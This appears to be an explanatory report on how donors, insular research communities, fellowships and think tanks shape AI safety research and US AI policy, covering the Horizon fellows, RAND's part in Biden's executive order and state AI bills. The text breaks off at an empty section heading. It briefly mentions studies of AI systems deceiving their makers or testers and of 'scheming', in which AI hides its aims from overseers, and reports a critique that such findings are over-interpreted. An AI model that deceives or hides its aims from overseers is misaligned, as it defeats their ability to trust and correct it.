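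The paper opens with an imaginary undergraduate who worries about the ethics of computing. She joins a student group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows debates about AI on online forums and takes a job at a company that builds language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers posted on the same forums. Each step moves her closer to people who think alike, though nobody has paid her to change her mind.

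Ahmed and her co-authors described one community and chose not to examine parallel groups such as AI ethics in depth. Their study therefore cannot show that AI safety is more closed than other fields, most of which have their own jargon, meeting places and career advice too. It also doesn't measure what members would have believed if they had never joined.

The study appeared in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), a special issue of the journal First Monday whose contributors reviewed one another's papers. On the podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), the issue's editors said that several of the papers had struggled to get published, partly because earlier reviewers thought them too negative about the computing community. AI safety researchers built their own outlets for a similar reason, since most academics long dismissed them as a fringe.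 Anyone who gives less weight to their work because sympathetic colleagues reviewed it should treat this study the same way.

### Grants and careers

A grant affects a field most when it pays for a position, because the person hired will train newcomers, review applications and recommend people for jobs. But a grant can also direct research toward the donor's preferred questions even if the recipient doesn't share the donor's outlook. Ahmed told Hendrix that the FTX Future Fund paid for some computer science professors to skip a term's teaching and do research. She said the professors thought of it as just another grant and didn't look into the ideas behind it.

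Researchers disagree about whether grantmakers made mechanistic interpretability fashionable. This research tries to work out which computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Researchers who study language processing complained that the newcomers rarely engaged with mainstream conferences and kept reinventing existing methods. The academics Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked in a 2024 paper that students need advisers, funders need recipients and there is free pizza.

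Interpretability may simply have become popular because it looked promising and students could do it on small models. Google DeepMind announced it was pulling back from some of its interpretability work the week Transformer's article appeared, so such a fashion can weaken even at a leading lab.

Training programmes also limit who enters the field. Applications to MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now almost as low as Harvard's. According to Transformer, a small group of donors close to effective altruism funds MATS and similar programmes. With so many applicants for each place, the mentors' idea of a good project strongly influences who becomes a safety researcher.

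Hiring favours people the employer already knows. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently been choosing members for a new team, told Transformer that an employer has to vet a stranger but not a friend. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has hired former staff of Coefficient, Longview Philanthropy and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. Transformer's sources said people generally handle such ties in good faith. Even so, a newcomer whose mentor, employer and funder all know one another may hear the same opinion from each and assume they reached it independently.

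Some insiders have noticed a problem with recruiting. *Now What?*, a LessWrong post, describes a "pyramid scheme argument" in which a recruiter reasons that bringing in two more people "like me" would double his impact. The post argues that if everyone did this, nobody would do the research.

### Forums, prizes and forecasts

Many alignment researchers publish first on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, mainly for speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". On the forums, authors get detailed comments within days. To join the Alignment Forum, even professional alignment researchers must first win the trust of existing members, usually by posting good work on LessWrong.

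David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside academia why they didn't submit to ordinary conferences. They said they were busy, didn't know how to write that kind of paper, and already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. But people who write only for colleagues have little chance of finding out who else is worth talking to.

If funders and communities shape which ideas the field takes up, one result would be weak outside checking, and there is a little evidence of it. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external stress test of its main claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. Navaie did the coding alone and had no comparison group from mainstream AI, where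 independent checks may be just as rare. Nine of the ten papers did discuss their own limitations seriously.

One reader who replied to Transformer disputed the description of the field as a closed world. The reader wrote that most MATS scholars publish at a main conference, that MATS helps sponsor the large conference NeurIPS, and that the criticism hardly applies to AI governance research. The reader gave no figures, but publication records would show whether the first claim is true.

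Prize competitions let a funder set a question for far more people than it pays. Suppose a foundation offers $100,000 for the best essay on how AI systems might deceive their makers, and 200 people each spend 50 hours on an entry. The foundation has obtained 10,000 hours of work for $10 an hour, and all 200 entrants have learned from the judging criteria what it considers a good answer. A prize for the best argument against the foundation's own position would draw effort in the same way, so a competition's effect on the field depends on the question the funder chooses.

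Forecasts of AI progress affect which work seems worth doing. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people at most intellectual work) to take off in two years may feel there is no time to write papers. The same person would see little point in a six-year study of how courts handle automated decisions, but might fund a quick experiment on a current model. A grantmaker who expects AGI soon can therefore leave whole subjects unfunded without thinking them unimportant. This is sensible if the forecast is right, but otherwise the field will have skipped slower work it had time to do.

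The habit of forecasting has also spread beyond the field. Hendrix recalled that Senator Chuck Schumer once went round the room at a forum on AI and asked people for their p(doom), a question that anyone who rejects this kind of forecasting can't answer with a number.

### Who decides what counts as "safety"?

The term "AI safety" is ambiguous. On the simplest definition, a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that this doesn't fit how researchers and organisations in the field think and talk. The definition would include a study of biased hiring software, but many people who work in AI safety would call that ethics, and a funder with a budget for "AI safety" may never see the application.

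In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Serena Oduro tried to measure the results of this division. They used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, based on their titles and abstracts. Safety papers grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total and overtook ethics papers. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

The growth is informative, but the figure on race is partly a result of the method. The model had to give each paper one label, and its instructions defined ethics as research on harms such as discrimination, and safety as research on misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. A paper mainly about racial discrimination would therefore almost always be labelled ethics. Silva acknowledges that the definitions are the study's main design decision, and would reply that they match the boundary the field's own institutions have drawn.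 That is a fair point about the boundary, but it is less useful for judging whether safety researchers avoid race or simply work on something else.

### The cost of displeasing a funder

When grantees drop an idea because a funder might dislike it, they leave little evidence. The clearest testimony about self-censorship comes instead from a former OpenAI employee, who feared professional retaliation and asked for anonymity. The employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, legal and communications staff closely reviewed papers before publication, and that most of their comments concerned how the work would look. According to the employee, people began to avoid projects that they didn't expect to pass this review.

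A former OpenAI researcher also told the magazine that the bar was much lower for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. If these accounts are accurate, OpenAI's interests muted warnings from its staff, which is the opposite of what David Sacks and other critics of donor-funded alarm describe. But the accounts are anonymous and concern a single company.

The evidence on philanthropic funders is mixed. The Center for AI Safety has depended heavily on Open Philanthropy, yet its director, Hendrycks, publicly blamed grantmakers for a research fashion. Coefficient is the main funder of Transformer, which discloses this in the same article that criticises the field's dependence on a few donors. These examples show that grantees can criticise funders, but Hendrycks is well known and Transformer has a reputation for independence to protect. Someone applying for a first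 grant has neither protection. Navaie cites another critic, Williams, who warns that deference to high-status people and pressure to write in the approved style could "throttle paradigm-breaking ideas".

A funder's name can also hurt a project's reputation. Ahmed told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had seen forum posts suggesting that people play down a project's connection to effective altruism, though she didn't say how many. An audience member at Princeton had asked her whether the field disclosed its funding as researchers with tobacco money must, and she thought its culture was closer to the opposite. Some grantees do disclose their funding, as Transformer did, but any project that hides the connection fails the disclosure test.

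The community's habits may also have limited its politics. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a technical community focused on existential risk warned of the danger before it had built a broad coalition. A field that recruits through research fellowships will find more people who can design experiments than people who can organise town meetings. Anton Leicht's complaint that safety groups in Washington use narrow tactics is consistent with this.

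### The argument about eugenics and utopia

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a 2024 paper by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, gives the most sweeping account of where the field's ideas come from. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are movements that expect technology to transform or surpass humanity. Torres spent ten years in these circles, working largely on AI safety, and later became one of their fiercest critics.

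They argue that profit explains why Microsoft and Google put billions into AI, but not why anyone set out to build AGI in the first place. Torres told Hendrix that two founders of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, already had a long history in the movement, and that effective altruism and transhumanism heavily influenced OpenAI and Anthropic. On this account, the people racing to build AGI and the people warning about it got the idea from the same place, and both treat AGI as the most important event in history, one that will lead to either utopia or extinction.

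Gebru and Torres trace the values behind the movement to build AGI to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They argue that eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread in that movement, and that companies use the language of safety to evade accountability for the resulting harm. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which engineers know how to test.

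Torres's point about definitions may be the hardest to dismiss, because anyone can check it in the texts. In much of this literature, an existential catastrophe is anything that would permanently prevent a vast, technologically advanced future, and "humanity" can include descendants who are no longer biologically human. Under the broader definition, *Homo sapiens* could be replaced without that counting as human extinction. A senator who agrees that preventing human extinction is a priority probably doesn't have these definitions in mind.

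The argument that the ideology is harmful today because of its origins is weaker. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the idea of statistical correlation, and nobody rejects correlation for that reason. Gebru and Torres would answer that the old attitudes persist and still do harm. But biased data and careless testing also produce biased systems, including at companies that don't share the ideology. To show that the ideology causes the harm, researchers would need to find more harm where the ideology is stronger.

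Torres also concedes that many people at these companies reject the worldview or don't know how close they are to it. The theory therefore explains the founding of the labs better than what their thousands of employees do now. Torres's further claim that we almost certainly wouldn't be talking about AGI without these ideologies is hard to test. A commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot*, a post on an EA forum, doubts that the AI safety community introduced such ideas, since *2001: A Space Odyssey* came out in 1968 and *The Terminator* in 1984. But the earlier films don't explain why the labs were founded.

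The theory does not undermine the ordinary worry that an AI system could kill everyone now alive, which a person can have even if they think digital utopias are absurd.

### How much the field disagrees

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked them to answer from their own picture of the world rather than defer to others. They reached no consensus on what mistakes the field had made, which is some evidence that funders and forums had not imposed a party line. However, the mistakes they named included insularity and too little independent thought.

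These opinions are now more than two years old. The questions also limited how far the experts could disagree. In one, they had to imagine how "we" had prevented the catastrophe, and in another, they had to say which research would most reduce existential risk. They could disagree vigorously on both without ever having considered whether a catastrophe was likely.

The field's factions disagree about what to do. A forum post, *aog's Shortform*, describes two influential clusters. One includes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, LessWrong and PauseAI, and wants to pause or stop AI development. The other includes Redwood Research, METR and Anthropic, and works on practical techniques for making systems safer. aog defends such "intellectual scenes" because people who share a framework can develop ideas that would sound odd to outsiders. A small, insular group can explore a strange idea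 for years before it has to persuade a sceptical reviewer, an advantage that critics seldom consider.

*What holds AI safety together?* gives a less anecdotal picture by mapping co-authorship across 200 papers. It finds clusters of similar institutions with many links between them. The three big labs were more inward-looking than universities and nonprofits. Assortativity was 0.087, where 1 would mean that authors worked only with others like themselves and 0 that they showed no such preference. But the compilers chose the papers by hand, starting from well-known ones and searching LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and X, so the sample probably left out people the community ignores.

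*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) found that over 80% of collaborations across 6,442 papers stayed within either safety or ethics, and that few papers bridged the two. If the fields were equal in size and people chose co-authors at random, about half of collaborations would cross between them. So the separation is real, though specialists in most subjects prefer to work with one another. Together, the two studies suggest that AI safety researchers work closely with each other but have much less contact with AI ethics, the nearest neighbouring field.

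Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people who take the danger seriously. Transformer quotes a group of researchers who compared work on "scheming", in which AI systems hide their aims from their overseers, with research on ape language about 50 years ago, when enthusiastic scientists read too much into what their animals did. The group points out that a small, overlapping set of authors wrote most of the scheming papers, and that worried researchers may be prone to over-interpret a model's behaviour as "rogue". This form of the insularity complaint is useful because other researchers can test it by rerunning the experiments.

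### What funding does to drug research

Medicine has been measuring how sponsors affect research for much longer. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) pooled the findings of 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. A risk ratio of 1 means that the outcome being compared was equally common in both groups.

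| How often studies had... | Risk ratio, company-sponsored against others | 95% confidence interval | Papers pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on efficacy | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions that agreed with their results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a treatment worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 company-sponsored studies found the same. Cochrane rates the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy and low for conclusions. The result for harms is too uncertain to show a difference in either direction.

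The company-sponsored studies did no worse than the others on most standard checks for bias, and they more often reported satisfactory blinding (keeping patients or doctors unaware of who gets which treatment). So the bias probably came from something those checks miss. A sponsor can affect a study in ways including the framing of the question, the design, the analysis, selective reporting and favourable "spin" in the conclusions (Medical Xpress, 2017).

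The comparison between drug company funding and AI safety funding holds only in part, because a philanthropist has no drug to sell. Coefficient doesn't earn more when a paper finds that a model deceives its testers. But a donor may have spent years defending a strong view, and the choice of which questions to fund has the same effect whatever the motive. A foundation that funds ten studies of deception and none of hiring software will tilt the literature toward deception, even if every paper is honest and careful.

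The comparison fits frontier labs better, since a lab that tests its own model is studying a product it sells. Going by the drug studies, such research would probably lean towards reassuring findings, which is also what the former OpenAI staff described.

Drug trials are also numerous, have many different sponsors and address similar questions, so Cochrane's team could compare them by source of funding. AI safety has few studies of the same question by differently funded teams, and one foundation pays for so much of the work that a comparison group of studies it didn't fund would be small.

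### Selection or influence?

There is good evidence that funders and communities select people. Programmes accept few of their many applicants, employers prefer people they know, and donors look for researchers who share their concerns. The evidence that philanthropic money changes what those people say is much weaker. It consists mostly of plausible reasoning and remarks that critics have seen on forums.

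Selection and influence are also hard to separate. In Ahmed's example, if one foundation had paid for the undergraduate's student group, then her fellowship, and finally her job, its staff could truthfully say at each stage that they had chosen someone who already agreed with them. But she came to agree in a group the foundation had funded, so it may have begun influencing her views five years before she got the job.

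Fellowship programmes could test whether they influence what people think about AI by comparing applicants who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one. These two groups should be much alike at the start. A programme could ask both groups the same questions about AI when they apply and again three years later. If those who got in had become more worried than those who didn't, that would be evidence of influence. If both groups were equally worried but only those who got in still worked on AI safety, the programme would have changed their careers but not their opinions.

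Even that wouldn't show whose opinions were correct. Navaie proposes that funders set aside 5% to 10% of their safety research budgets for teams that try to refute prominent claims. Teams would compete for the money by submitting credible plans. A failed replication would count against a claim whether the original researcher had always believed it or had adopted it from a funder.

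## Did think tanks and funded staff steer government policy?

Some of the donors who pay for AI safety research also pay for people who advise governments. A think tank or fellowship can lend a government office a staff member, draft text for a bill or an order, or send a witness to a hearing. Its expert has more influence when nobody else involved understands the subject. Reporters have found plenty of evidence that donor-funded experts reached important offices in Washington and some evidence that they wrote official text. There is much less evidence that they changed what governments did.

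### Why Congress borrows its experts

Congress used to employ its own technical advisers. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 reports in 23 years and cost $22 million a year when Congress abolished it in the 1990s. The Government Accountability Office now has a technology team of more than 100 people, which Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute calls "better than nothing". Many congressional staff still look for help outside Congress. Samuel Hammond, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, said they come to him because "my boss wants to do something on AI" and they have no further instructions.

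A fellow on loan to an office like that has a lot of freedom. Suppose a senator asks for ideas on preventing AI accidents. The fellow decides which six people to phone and which three proposals go into the memo. The senator picks one of the three and may never hear about any proposal the fellow left out.

Fellows are also junior, which limits what they can do. Victoria Houed spent a year in the House Speaker's office through TechCongress, a fellowship that has placed 140 technologists. In Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026), she said that leadership posts, committee seats and seniority matter more there than good ideas. But she helped write an antitrust report on digital markets, so fellows sometimes contribute to work that large technology companies would not want.

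### The Horizon fellows

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit then about a year old. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised where they worked. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, Chuck Schumer's top lieutenants on AI legislation, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. Senator Richard Blumenthal had one who had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee, think tanks, and the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

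Critics feared that the network would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict technology firms immediately. Many of Politico's sources called the arrangement a conflict of interest. Lazzaro called the influence covert, which is too strong, because Horizon publishes profiles of its fellows and its director, Remco Zwetsloot, discussed its funding the following month in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). But someone reading a senator's bill would have had no reason to look for those profiles.

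Open Philanthropy incubated the programme and provided almost $3 million for its 2022 class. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later reported that Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Millions more came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money from many wealthy donors, so the original source is harder to identify.

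Zwetsloot told The Chronicle that fellows get about ten weeks of part-time training and then talk to possible hosts until both sides agree on a match. Horizon pays most of them a base salary of $105,000. The fellow and the host choose the work, and Horizon turns down donors who seem to want particular policy outcomes. One fellow helped run the government's free Covid test programme, and others worked on auditing AI tools for equity.

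Zwetsloot's answers deal more with whether donors give instructions than with how fellows are selected. An office that can get a free AI expert from Horizon will often take one, so it matters who gets into the programme even if nobody tells the fellows what to write. Horizon says it doesn't screen applicants for ideology. Some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI, which is useful evidence because anyone can read them.

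The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows that Horizon had placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The newspaper's best lead on a fellow affecting policy is the GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who hosted a fellow, introduced in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign buyers of the most advanced chips. His office didn't respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence act, but Congress left it out of the final one. Banks had been pressing Nvidia over its dealings with China, so he may well have wanted such a law without the fellow's influence.

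### The fellows that AI companies helped pay for

In December 2023 Politico reported on a similar arrangement, partly funded by industry. The American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes the journal Science, had sent six AI specialists to work in the Senate for a year. Asia Business Daily relayed the details in *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the programme's funds, and the rest came from foundations, nonprofits and individuals.

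The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive then advising OpenAI, who proposed it to the head of AAAS over dinner in July. Within weeks, the association decided to go ahead. Mundie said it was a personal initiative that he had never discussed with any company he worked for, though he had told "friends" about it and left the decision to them.

One of the six, the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, worked for Senator Mark Kelly. According to slides from a later talk (Wagstaff, 2026), she interviewed on 15 August, was offered the job three days later and flew to Washington on 30 August. Her work included technical analysis of proposed AI laws. Another of the six had worked at Microsoft and Meta. A third came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group with roots in effective altruism, so company money helped bring someone from the safety field to work in the Senate.

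AAAS defended itself much as Horizon had, saying the companies played no part in choosing or placing fellows. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected to both programmes because he thinks people who help write laws shouldn't depend on money from anyone with an interest in those laws. Kosar is less concerned about outside fellowships but asks why Congress doesn't hire the experts itself.

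Horizon relied more on a single donor than the AAAS programme did on its five companies combined. But those companies sold the products that senators were considering regulating, so they had a more direct interest than a philanthropist usually has. Moskovitz did have a stake in Anthropic. He moved it to his charity in 2025, when it was reportedly worth about $500 million, to avoid the appearance of a conflict. Neither Lazzaro nor Asia Business Daily identifies any bill text that a fellow changed to suit a donor.

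Privately funded government staff were controversial before either programme existed. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) covers Schmidt Futures, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's philanthropic initiative, which indirectly paid the salaries of several people in the White House science office while Schmidt was investing heavily in AI companies.

### RAND and President Biden's order

The strongest evidence that a donor-funded organisation wrote policy concerns the RAND Corporation, a large research institute that has advised the US government since the 1940s. Section 4 of President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training, their safety tests and who held the model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who wanted to copy the model would need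 them. In December 2023, VentureBeat, citing Politico, wrote that RAND researchers had been key influences on these requirements and that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year.

Senator Ted Cruz (2024), then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out the case in a letter to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny. Relying on Politico, Cruz wrote that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts for Biden's order, especially for section 4. He added that the order included all six recommendations that a senior RAND scientist had made in testimony to Congress. The scientist, Alstott (2023), gave that testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, on 19 September, less than six weeks before Biden signed the order.

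The overlap fits Cruz's account, but it doesn't show who had the ideas first. Officials usually need months to prepare an order of this size, so the White House may have settled on some of these measures before Alstott testified. RAND could also have helped it choose those earlier measures.

RAND doesn't deny helping with Biden's executive order. The Washington Examiner reported that Matheny told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed" an executive action due the following week. According to Cruz, a spokesperson described RAND's contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) reports that RAND also replied that it exists to do research and share it.

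Sella Nevo, who directs a RAND centre on biological threats and emerging technology, told VentureBeat that informing policymakers "is literally what we do". He said his own centre was not directly involved in the order. He also pointed out that AI companies had made voluntary commitments to the White House on securing model weights months before RAND published its report on the subject. At least one part of section 4 therefore had another source.

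Cruz is less reliable on RAND's motives. He called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", although most of its money came from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. He also listed Matheny as a current member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board. VentureBeat had reported that Matheny's term would end in December 2023, nine months before Cruz wrote.

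Cruz put Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND at $16 million, less than 5% of RAND's annual revenue, which ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future* gives as over $350 million. The grants were for work on emerging technology. RAND as a whole could easily survive without the money, but a single team might not.

Much of the order had little to do with catastrophic risk. A White House (2024) fact sheet on the order's results listed work on labelling AI-generated content and a task force to help build data centres, as well as a scheme for screening orders of synthetic DNA. RAND helped write an important part of the order, but even on Cruz's account it did not write all of it.

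### Georgetown's think tank and its critics

Matheny had earlier founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all its funding at the time. Matheny joined the Biden White House in 2021 and hired Ben Buchanan, a senior CSET colleague, to work on AI policy.

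Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary while he worked in the White House, and the federal government reimbursed the university every month. Horizon, by contrast, pays its fellows with donors' money. Buchanan became one of the main designers of limits on exporting advanced chips to China. He told the newspaper that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

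Moskovitz invested in Anthropic at about the time Buchanan took the job, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the chip controls. This sequence doesn't show that anyone did Anthropic a favour. Many national security officials wanted the controls because they feared China's military would use the chips.

Experts from RAND and CSET also testified to Congress repeatedly in 2023, though usually alongside people with other interests. Matheny appeared at a Senate hearing in March with the head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University (U.S. Senate, 2023). At a House Science Committee hearing in June, RAND and CSET experts appeared with witnesses from the AI company Hugging Face and the investment firm Lux Capital (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

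Alstott's September hearing, the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023), was narrower. Its three witnesses were Alstott, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, and the head of CSET. Two of them worked for institutions that had large Open Philanthropy grants. A senator who heard those two recommend the same thing might not have known that they shared a funder.

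The funders of think tanks that oppose AI rules are harder to identify, because US charities generally don't have to name their donors publicly. Open Philanthropy published its grants, so reporters could add up its payments to CSET and RAND. Some industry groups also disclose their funders. Chamber of Progress, which campaigned against California's main AI safety bill, names Amazon and Google among its corporate partners. For think tanks that keep their donors private, a lack of stories about their funding may only mean that reporters didn't have the records.

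Political consultants also work on the industry's side. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* traces much of the campaign against AI laws to former employees of Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm. But the two camps overlap somewhat, since Horizon fellows have worked at the conservative Heritage Foundation as well as at RAND.

### The laws and orders they won and lost

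If donor-funded groups controlled AI policy, they should usually have got their way. Their results are mixed.

| Measure | What happened | Did the safety groups' position win? | What else helps explain the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order, October 2023 | Trump repealed it in January 2025 | Yes, for less than 15 months | ChatGPT's sudden success and the companies' earlier promises, then a change of president |
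| California's SB 1047, 2024 | The legislature passed it; Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it | No | Opposition from technology companies, investors and some Democrats in Congress |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Newsom signed it | In part | An expert group he had set up favoured transparency rules |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after negotiating changes | In part | California had just passed a similar law |
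| Ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, 2025 | The Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 | Yes | State officials of both parties and child-safety groups also opposed it |
| Trump's order against state AI laws, December 2025 | Trump signed it | No | Industry pressure and the president's dislike of regulation |
| Trump's AI security order, June 2026 | Trump signed it | In part | Alarm about AI systems' ability to find security flaws |

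The clearest test is SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. It would also have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. In California, an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to write it and campaigning for it. The political arm of the donor-funded Center for AI Safety was one of this bill's sponsors. The sponsors had access to lawmakers and helped write the text, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He objected that it regulated models by their size without considering how risky their uses were.

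A year later he signed SB 53, also by state senator Scott Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns, but it has no shutdown requirement. The safety groups had kept the issue under discussion and won a weaker law. In New York, the RAISE Act's supporters also got less than they wanted, and Hochul's changes brought the act closer to the California law.

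The fight over federal pre-emption, meaning a national law that overrides state ones, shows why a win doesn't prove influence. The safety groups opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws, but so did nearly everyone else who lobbied on behalf of the states. The vote against the ban was 99 to 1, and a small set of foundations can hardly take credit for a margin that wide.

Many voters also wanted stricter rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) cites a Pew survey in which 58% of US adults feared that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI. Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that much of Trump's own movement favoured regulation.

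The December 2025 order was a setback for the safety groups, but a president can't cancel a state law by decree. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. State legislators still introduced 1,346 AI bills across 48 states in the first months of 2026, by Transformer's count, far more than a few donor-funded groups could have written.

### Why Trump returned to some of Biden's ideas

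The US AI Safety Institute, the best-known creation of Biden's order, formally survived Trump's repeal of the order in January 2025, though the repeal looked like a complete defeat for the people who had helped write it. Fortune (2025) judged the institute "effectively done for" when reports appeared of mass layoffs at its parent agency, but the administration kept it and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

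By May 2026 Trump's team was close to adopting many Biden-era policies, according to Fortune (2026). David Sacks and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, then helped persuade Trump not to sign an order. But the administration issued an order on AI innovation and security on 2 June, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Rapid Reaction* (2026).

Americans for Responsible Innovation sent the White House recommendations while officials were preparing an order. It welcomed the order's sections on finding vulnerabilities and giving the government access to models before public release, and it asked Congress to make the protections mandatory. So the group had access to the White House and got some of what it wanted, while companies avoided binding rules. It credited the "massive wake-up call" of the previous two months, when AI had exposed serious security weaknesses, and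 did not claim that its own advice had changed anyone's mind.

Axios' *AI+ Government* made a similar argument that month. It describes a pattern in which a lab produces a frighteningly powerful model, officials scramble, states advance new laws, and Congress tries to set a national standard. That pattern explains the 2026 order better than donor influence does, since the administration had scrapped Biden's order and was denouncing effective altruists by September.

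Think tanks could still matter under this explanation, because frightened officials tend to use proposals that already exist, and RAND and others had spent years writing them. But a worried government might also think of early access to a powerful new model by itself. Early drafts of the June order and the accompanying emails would help show where the idea came from.

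## What part do law firms and lawyers play?

The claim that lawyers distort what the AI safety field says is less well documented than the claims about think tanks and influencers. Reporters have traced donors' money to think tanks and Senate offices, but hardly anyone has investigated law firms in the same way. Court filings, a few fee agreements and a lot of legal commentary are public, but they don't show that lawyers have changed what safety researchers study or believe.

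Lawyers also have opposing interests. Some lobby for AI companies, and others advise businesses on AI rules. Plaintiffs' firms sue chatbot makers for a share of the proceeds. Donors fund nonprofits to do legal research, and campaign groups and states go to court to change what AI companies do. A firm that OpenAI pays to lobby Congress wants the public to hear very different things from a firm that hopes for a settlement from OpenAI.

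### Lobbyists and defence lawyers

OpenAI did no federal lobbying until the last quarter of 2023, when it hired two large law firms. Bloomberg Law reported that DLA Piper began work in October and Akin in late November. Akin's team included Ed Pagano, the Obama administration's former liaison to the Senate, and Reggie Babin, a former chief counsel to Chuck Schumer, who was then the Senate majority leader.

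A lobbying firm is paid to advance what its client wants. Altman had already signed the May 2023 statement on extinction and asked Congress to regulate AI before OpenAI hired these two firms, so they can't be the source of the company's warnings. They may have affected which rules it asked for, but lobbying reports wouldn't show this because they list topics, not arguments.

OpenAI's courtroom lawyers have political connections too. After Florida sued the company in June 2026, Arnold (2026) reported in *Meet The Atty Repping OpenAI In Florida's Lawsuit* that OpenAI's lawyer had deep ties to Governor Ron DeSantis's administration. OpenAI then hired the brother of Pam Bondi, a former Florida attorney general, according to Law360's *OpenAI Adds Pam Bondi's Brother As Atty In Florida AG Suit*.

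AI companies also sue to stop laws they dislike. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026) describes xAI's challenge to an algorithmic discrimination law that requires developers of high-risk systems to disclose how they test for bias and carries a penalty of $20,000 per violation. In its complaint, xAI pointed out that Colorado's attorney general had called the law "really problematic".

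### Selling advice

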